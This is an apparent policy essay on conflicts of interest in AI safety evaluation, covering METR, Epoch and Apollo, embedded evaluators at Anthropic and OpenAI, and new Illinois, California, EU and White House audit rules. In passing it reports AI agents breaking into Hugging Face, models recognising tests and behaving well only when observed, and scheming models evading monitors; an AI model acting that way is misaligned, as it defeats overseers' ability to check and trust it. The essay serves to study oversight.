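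A developer can most easily put pressure on METR by granting or refusing it access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Nineteen were partnerships. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR can study a downloaded model without asking permission, but it needs OpenAI's permission to study an unreleased OpenAI model.

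Free tokens matter less than access because METR could presumably buy many of them with its $71 million in new commitments, at least for public models. Buying them would remove a gift from the companies METR assesses, but it would also give those companies donors' money. No amount of money would entitle METR to read an unreleased model's reasoning or interview the staff who trained it.

If a developer withdrew access in retaliation, outsiders might not find out. METR keeps its dealings with developers confidential, and its internal policy states that staff can easily leak information by confirming that METR lacks access to something. Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements except in official communication. These rules make developers more willing to share secrets with METR, but they also mean that individual researchers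 can't freely tell the public that a developer has stopped cooperating.

A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report thought METR needed its relationships with the companies more than the companies needed its evaluation. That was probably true in May, but the balance shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, because developers now needed credible outsiders to vouch for them.

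Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish and can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may also say publicly that it finds the cuts excessive, without revealing what they contained. These terms give METR much more freedom than those of the spring pilot, under which it often did not mention redactions at all. But Anthropic granted them voluntarily,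 when it badly wanted a respected evaluator, and could offer worse ones when the arrangement ends.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Relying on donations creates a different problem if most of the money comes from one source. Epoch is an extreme case. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch publishes amounts. These figures leave out gifts below $70,000 and income from clients. If Coefficient Giving stopped donating, Epoch would have to shrink or find a great deal of paid work.

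METR's funding looks more varied. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether two or three of them provide most of the money. One donor, Geoff Ralston, has a fund that invests in Apollo, a sign of how small this group of funders is.

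Some donors may own part of the companies that METR assesses. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR's money traced back to shares in Anthropic owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and that this helped explain METR's positive reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the claim but did not verify it. It cited Forbes estimates that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle, which could have been worth over $7 billion at the company's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving.

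METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among its supporters, which weakens Bass's argument, though METR says it has many other supporters. The connection is much clearer for Epoch, since Good Ventures has long been Coefficient Giving's main source of money. METR has a simpler tie to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, though he may since have sold or given away some of his shares.

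It is not obvious that such holdings affect METR's findings. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would have to learn about a damaging report in advance and persuade METR to soften it, or cut off funding afterwards. Tallinn and Moskovitz have given large sums to people who worry about AI risk, and might welcome a warning even if it cost their foundations money. But an evaluator may gain indirectly from a developer's success. When Anthropic's shares rise, foundations that own them can give more away, and safety organisations are likely to receive some of that money.

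Epoch has a similar link because it invests part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that this will give it more money when its work matters most. The stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, so any one company's share price probably makes little difference. But Epoch publishes influential forecasts of AI progress, and these investments give it a small stake in rapid growth.

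Donors can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. Infobae reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. People who give money because they fear AI may find a frightening result more valuable than a reassuring one. METR therefore faces pressure from developers to be mild and possibly from donors to be severe. These pressures need not cancel out, because donors have more influence over which risks METR studies, while developers have more over what it can see and publish.

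### Staff, friends and advice

METR's staff include people who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer, so an evaluator that refused to hire them would miss problems they could find. But these researchers may own shares in their former employer or hope to work there again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. A rule like this deals with the shares but not with the hope of a future job, which may pay several times as much as the researcher's current one.

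Friendships are even harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated someone there, would have to withdraw from the audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff to supervise Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

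Gyges is right that METR falls well short of the standard for financial auditors, and METR has not claimed to meet it. It is less clear whether METR should have to meet that standard now. The largest accounting firms can move a client to a partner in another city, but only a few hundred people may be qualified to assess a frontier developer, and many of them know each other. Excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead. But Moore and Bazerman's experiments are a reason not to rely on evaluators' good intentions, since people who took a client's side did not notice that doing so had changed their judgement.

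Evaluators can also benefit when their staff move to developers, because a former colleague inside a developer may know what they need to see. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni, who had earlier worked at Apollo, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about volunteering information to evaluators.

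METR also advises developers on their policies for managing severe risks. In 2023, it helped develop the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers have adopted policies based on that idea. METR's reputation is therefore at stake when it assesses how these policies work in practice. This differs from Andersen's paid consulting for Enron, but people can be reluctant to criticise their own ideas even when nobody paid for them.

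### FrontierMath and tests that become targets

Evaluators can help capabilities companies without softening a report or taking a payment. In its best-known research, METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long each task would take a person. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. The public needs such figures to see how quickly AI is advancing, but a developer can also use them to advertise its latest model, and may then train on similar tasks to get a better result next time.

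Epoch acknowledges more openly than most that many of its projects may help advance AI. It takes on a project if the main purpose is to improve public understanding. The most instructive example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024.

At first, Epoch did not reveal that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

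Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, apologised in January 2025. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some back to check OpenAI's results. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it solved about 10%. The difference between this and OpenAI's own result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

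Epoch's non-profit status did not prevent this. It had no shareholders, but it needed money for an expensive project and accepted a confidentiality clause to get it. Readers of the first results did not know that a company with a model to promote had commissioned the test and could see many of the answers. A for-profit evaluator that insisted on disclosing its funders would have served them better.

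METR's ban on payment would have stopped it from accepting such a contract. But METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which were unpaid, also came with confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator can accept limits on what it can say in exchange for access as well as money. Epoch has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has continued to work with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and now lists these projects on its website.

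## Rules on who may audit AI developers and who pays

METR and Apollo wrote their own rules about money, and either could change them at any time. In 2026, lawmakers began to write binding rules. Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and California passed two laws about organisations that audit AI. The European Union already had a code of practice that calls for outside evaluations, and in September six American companies signed an accord with President Trump promising to use external auditors or evaluators.

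| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Other services for the developer | Who sees the report | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Not mentioned, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The public and the state, with redactions | The attorney general can seek a fine |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may pay, at market rates | Depends on criteria the state has yet to write | No duty to publish | A court may take the audit into account |
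| California AB 1405 | Developer | Usually the developer | Auditors can't assess their own work | Developer | No set consequence |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not stated | Evaluator must not depend on the developer | The EU's AI Office | Developer must reconsider the risk; the AI Office can intervene |
| White House accord | Developer | Not stated | Not mentioned | A committee of the developer's board | Developer promises to fix the problem |
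| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR sells none | The public, with narrow redactions | METR can publish it |

Under every new AI rule in the table, the developer chooses who will examine it. Duflo and colleagues had found that audited firms likewise chose their auditors in every audit market they knew of.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar laws for frontier developers, but those only require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

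Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act also bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. The ban covers financial interests of any size, so on a literal reading Epoch would have to sell its shares in any developer it wanted to audit.

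Lawmakers did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell products to the developers it audits. If the term covers only ownership, Apollo could sell Watcher to a developer and audit the same developer a month later. A court might decide that a large software contract also counts, but the question will remain unsettled until someone brings a case.

A developer will have to show auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. METR had no comparable right of access when it tested GPT-4 in 2023.

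The standard they audit against is weaker. Each developer must write a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state doesn't prescribe how strict the framework must be, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it, so a company that promises little can pass easily. If the law had applied in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons for weakening its pledge to pause, and its next auditor would have checked it against the weaker version.

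The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might threaten security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why. The state's copy is also redacted, and the audit provisions give officials no clear right to read the removed passages, even if they suspect that a cut hides something embarrassing.

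A bad audit report brings no automatic penalty, but if it shows that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would cost it more than the fine, especially now that its shares trade publicly.

The act sets no penalty for an auditor who is too lenient. Illinois won't license auditors, or repeat a sample of their work as the colleges did in Gujarat, so a lenient auditor risks mainly its reputation. In DeAngelo's terms, Illinois has made it easier for auditors to discover problems but has done little to give them an incentive to report what they find.

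### California's two laws

California has focused more on the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency must work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It will also decide when to withdraw that status, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the law as the first of its kind in the country. The law doesn't require companies to hire a designated organisation to assess them. A designated organisation can charge the companies it assesses market-rate fees, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

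Earlier versions of the bill gave developers more reason to take part. Certification would at first have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by its AI, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence.

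This change probably makes audits more honest but less common. Legal protection would have made a favourable report very valuable, so developers would have looked for the verifier most likely to give them one. Without that protection, a developer gains less from a lenient verifier but also has less reason to hire any verifier.

AB 1405 has the strictest rules on conflicts of interest. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may audit the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main restrictions:

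- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count.
- It can't assess anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for what is under audit.
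- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part.

These rules cover much of what Apollo's published policy leaves out. If Apollo's engineers had installed and adapted Watcher for a developer, Apollo probably couldn't audit controls that relied on it. A developer that had signed up for the standard version would be a harder case, since Apollo wouldn't have built anything specifically for that company. Apollo might still break the wider rule on business relationships if the contract was large enough.

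The restriction on auditors taking jobs at developers became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a company for twelve months after auditing it. Under the final version, an auditor can join the developer immediately after the audit, provided that nobody discussed the job before the audit ended. The hope of such a job could influence an auditor before anyone makes an offer.

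The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general, but must first give it a chance to correct the problem. Accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the new independence rules, and their licensing board handles complaints about them. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

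Most of what METR and Apollo do now would fall outside the register, because they study how dangerous a model is rather than whether a company's controls satisfy state law. Apollo could sell a developer both Watcher and a test for scheming without breaking AB 1405.

### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering this kind of evaluation. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree that qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, will test models that could pose systemic risks. The evaluators must be independent of the developer, financially and otherwise, and the developer must not control their conclusions. Developers pass the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission.

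The requirement for an outside test has two large exceptions. A developer can skip the test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. For that search, the code suggests a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that offered low fees or unattractive terms might find nobody and so avoid the test, though it would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

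The EU's AI Office has more power than any American regulator to follow up on an audit. Under the AI Act, it can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

The one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to agree on standards.

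External assessors under the accord examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a separate question from whether those controls are sufficient. An auditor could confirm that a monitor blocks everything it was built to block while a scheming model does something nobody thought to monitor.

Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He has also set up an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn their promises into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, the promises would matter less than the details missing from the accord, above all who picks the auditor and who can read the auditor's report.

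### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement on 12 September and that OpenAI promised a similar approach. METR's six employees at Anthropic use company laptops and offices, but they can't see customers' data, legal advice or the design of Anthropic's models.

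Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic. METR has separated the team from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what its six members have learned. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer colleagues could notice if the team became too sympathetic to the company.

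Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

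SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may widen its access afterwards. An organisation that hopes to move to a better tier has a reason to be agreeable, and Anthropic can stop it from publishing in the meantime.

Anthropic is also arranging evaluations with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it makes money when companies trust Claude. Accenture may keep Faculty's evaluators well apart from its consultants, as accounting firms say they do, but it would still have trouble meeting the standard in the evaluators' open letter, which rules out other significant business with the developer.

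OpenAI chose Apollo Research for its four-month pilot with six evaluators. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo had posted shortly before, on 30 September, proposes that evaluators should test specific claims and report on them publicly. A day later, Apollo listed four claims that it thinks every developer must support to show that a model is safe from scheming, and argued that verifying them takes deep, persistent access.

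Apollo may gain a good deal from this proposal. If developers or regulators accept that only embedded experts in scheming can check these claims, they will need organisations like Apollo, which normally charges for its time. Hobbhahn also told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He may well be right, and other researchers have reported that models increasingly recognise tests, but his claim is also a reason to buy more of what Apollo sells.

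Public reports that assess specific claims would also put some pressure on Apollo. If an evaluator confirms a developer's claim that it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, a later investigation could prove the evaluator wrong. A statement that the developer's approach seems broadly reasonable is much harder to disprove.

### What closer access does to findings

Closer access should help evaluators discover more. An outside tester sees how a model behaves in a test. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that a model's awareness of being tested can undermine such assessments, so evaluators need to look inside the model (*All Governances Papers*). An embedded evaluator can also examine the training that led a model to behave well only when observed. Staff can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't have known to ask about.

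Extensive access is of little use without time to read the material. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a small team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable.

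Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why its supervisors had missed so much, people he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in. One reported seeing this begin within weeks.

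METR's team may be more exposed to this danger than bank examiners. The law gives examiners access that a bank can't revoke, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

Closer access therefore probably gives evaluators better evidence but makes them more reluctant to use it. The better evidence is still worth having, because even an independent evaluator can't report a problem it can't see. But a developer that wants others to trust the findings should give up some control. It could agree in advance how long the arrangement will last and let evaluators announce if it ends early. METR proposed some similar protections the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access.

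### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

A pooled fund would remove the most direct pressure on auditors. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee to a regulator, which would choose and pay the developer's auditor. A developer that received a harsh report could not dismiss the auditor or withhold payment.

The fee could be small. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's current revenue would raise about $68 million a year, almost as much as METR's donors committed in six months. That would pay for a team much larger than six people, at salaries closer to what developers offer.

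Illinois's law already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, and gives auditors a legal right to see what they need. The levy pays only for the officials, as the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does, and the developers still hire the auditors. Lawmakers could add the auditors' fees to the levy and let the state assign the auditors.

A regulator can assign auditors well only if it knows which ones are competent. In Gujarat, an established pollution regulator could work with trained engineers and a legal limit on each pollutant. In Illinois, the emergency management agency would assign the auditors, and it can't be expected to know who is good at detecting a scheming model. California's plan to designate expert organisations could provide a list of competent auditors. If a regulator chose at random from that list, auditors wouldn't need to please anyone to get work,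 but companies that disliked the system would have a strong reason to lobby over who was on the list.

Regular rotation would waste more time in AI auditing than in Gujarat, because an embedded evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains its models. Replacing individual evaluators every few years while keeping the same organisation is a reasonable compromise, because the new evaluators have no personal ties to the developer and can still read their predecessors' notes. But this does not help if the organisation itself depends on keeping the developer as a client.

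Banning auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit would solve part of that problem, and would affect Apollo more than METR. Such a ban is easy to enforce because outsiders can often see what a company sells. AB 1405 comes close to one for the audits it covers. If the same rule applied to tests of dangerous capabilities, Apollo would have to choose, for each developer, between evaluating it and selling it Watcher. Apollo could still evaluate developers and sell Watcher if it sold the product mainly to ordinary businesses, though that would move it further from frontier safety.

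Governments can also employ the evaluators. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so it doesn't need developers' money. It has tested models before their release and published free software for running evaluations. But British law gives it no right to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' cooperation, much as METR does. The British government also has agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about using their AI in public services and encouraging investment. Ministers might therefore be unhappy with a report that embarrassed one of these companies, whatever UK AISI's researchers thought.

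The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that launched in January 2026, is trying to set standards without selling audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI proposed four assurance levels, which rise with the depth of the auditor's access and with how hard it would be for a developer to deceive the auditor. Publishing an audit's level would stop a company from presenting a few days of outside testing as a thorough investigation. The auditor would be just as dependent on the client, though, so the levels would have to accompany rules about payment.

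### Whether there are enough evaluators

Critics of strict rules argue that the field is too young for them. According to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She also warned that a register would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has treated outside assessment as a complement to developers' own tests. Those tests remain the main source of evidence when few outsiders can repeat them.

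Qualified auditors are scarce, but most conflicts of interest involve only one developer. Someone who has just left OpenAI can still assess Google. Suppose 120 people could do this work, and six developers each need a team of ten. If a rule excluded 20 people from assessing each developer because they had recently worked there or owned its shares, 100 could still assess it. Rules about individuals therefore reduce the supply of auditors less than they seem to, provided that somebody can assign auditors to different developers.

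Rules that apply to whole organisations have greater drawbacks because they can leave too few auditors to choose from. If only four organisations could audit a developer, a ban on other services would exclude one that sold it software, and compulsory rotation would exclude another that had just finished its term as auditor. If one of the remaining two were busy, the developer would have a single candidate, which could do careless work without fear of losing the job.

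The shortage also affects some tasks much more than others. Much of an Illinois audit is checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results and put the right person in charge. Accountants and security auditors already do similar work under strict independence rules. The Illinois law lets an auditor hire outside technical experts, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and bring in specialists to judge whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure.

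Lawmakers could therefore apply the full rules to compliance audits when those begin in 2028, and phase the rules in for the specialists. Until there are more specialists, those with a conflict of interest could contribute evidence but not sign the conclusion, and the report could disclose the conflict. Developers employ most of the people who can do this work, so they could speed up the transition by letting employees spend a year or two assessing another company. Those employees would first sell any shares in that company, and their old jobs would be guaranteed. An evaluator who expects to return to OpenAI would still have a conflict when assessing Anthropic, since a harsh report would help OpenAI, but a regulator could pair such people with evaluators who have no employer to return to.
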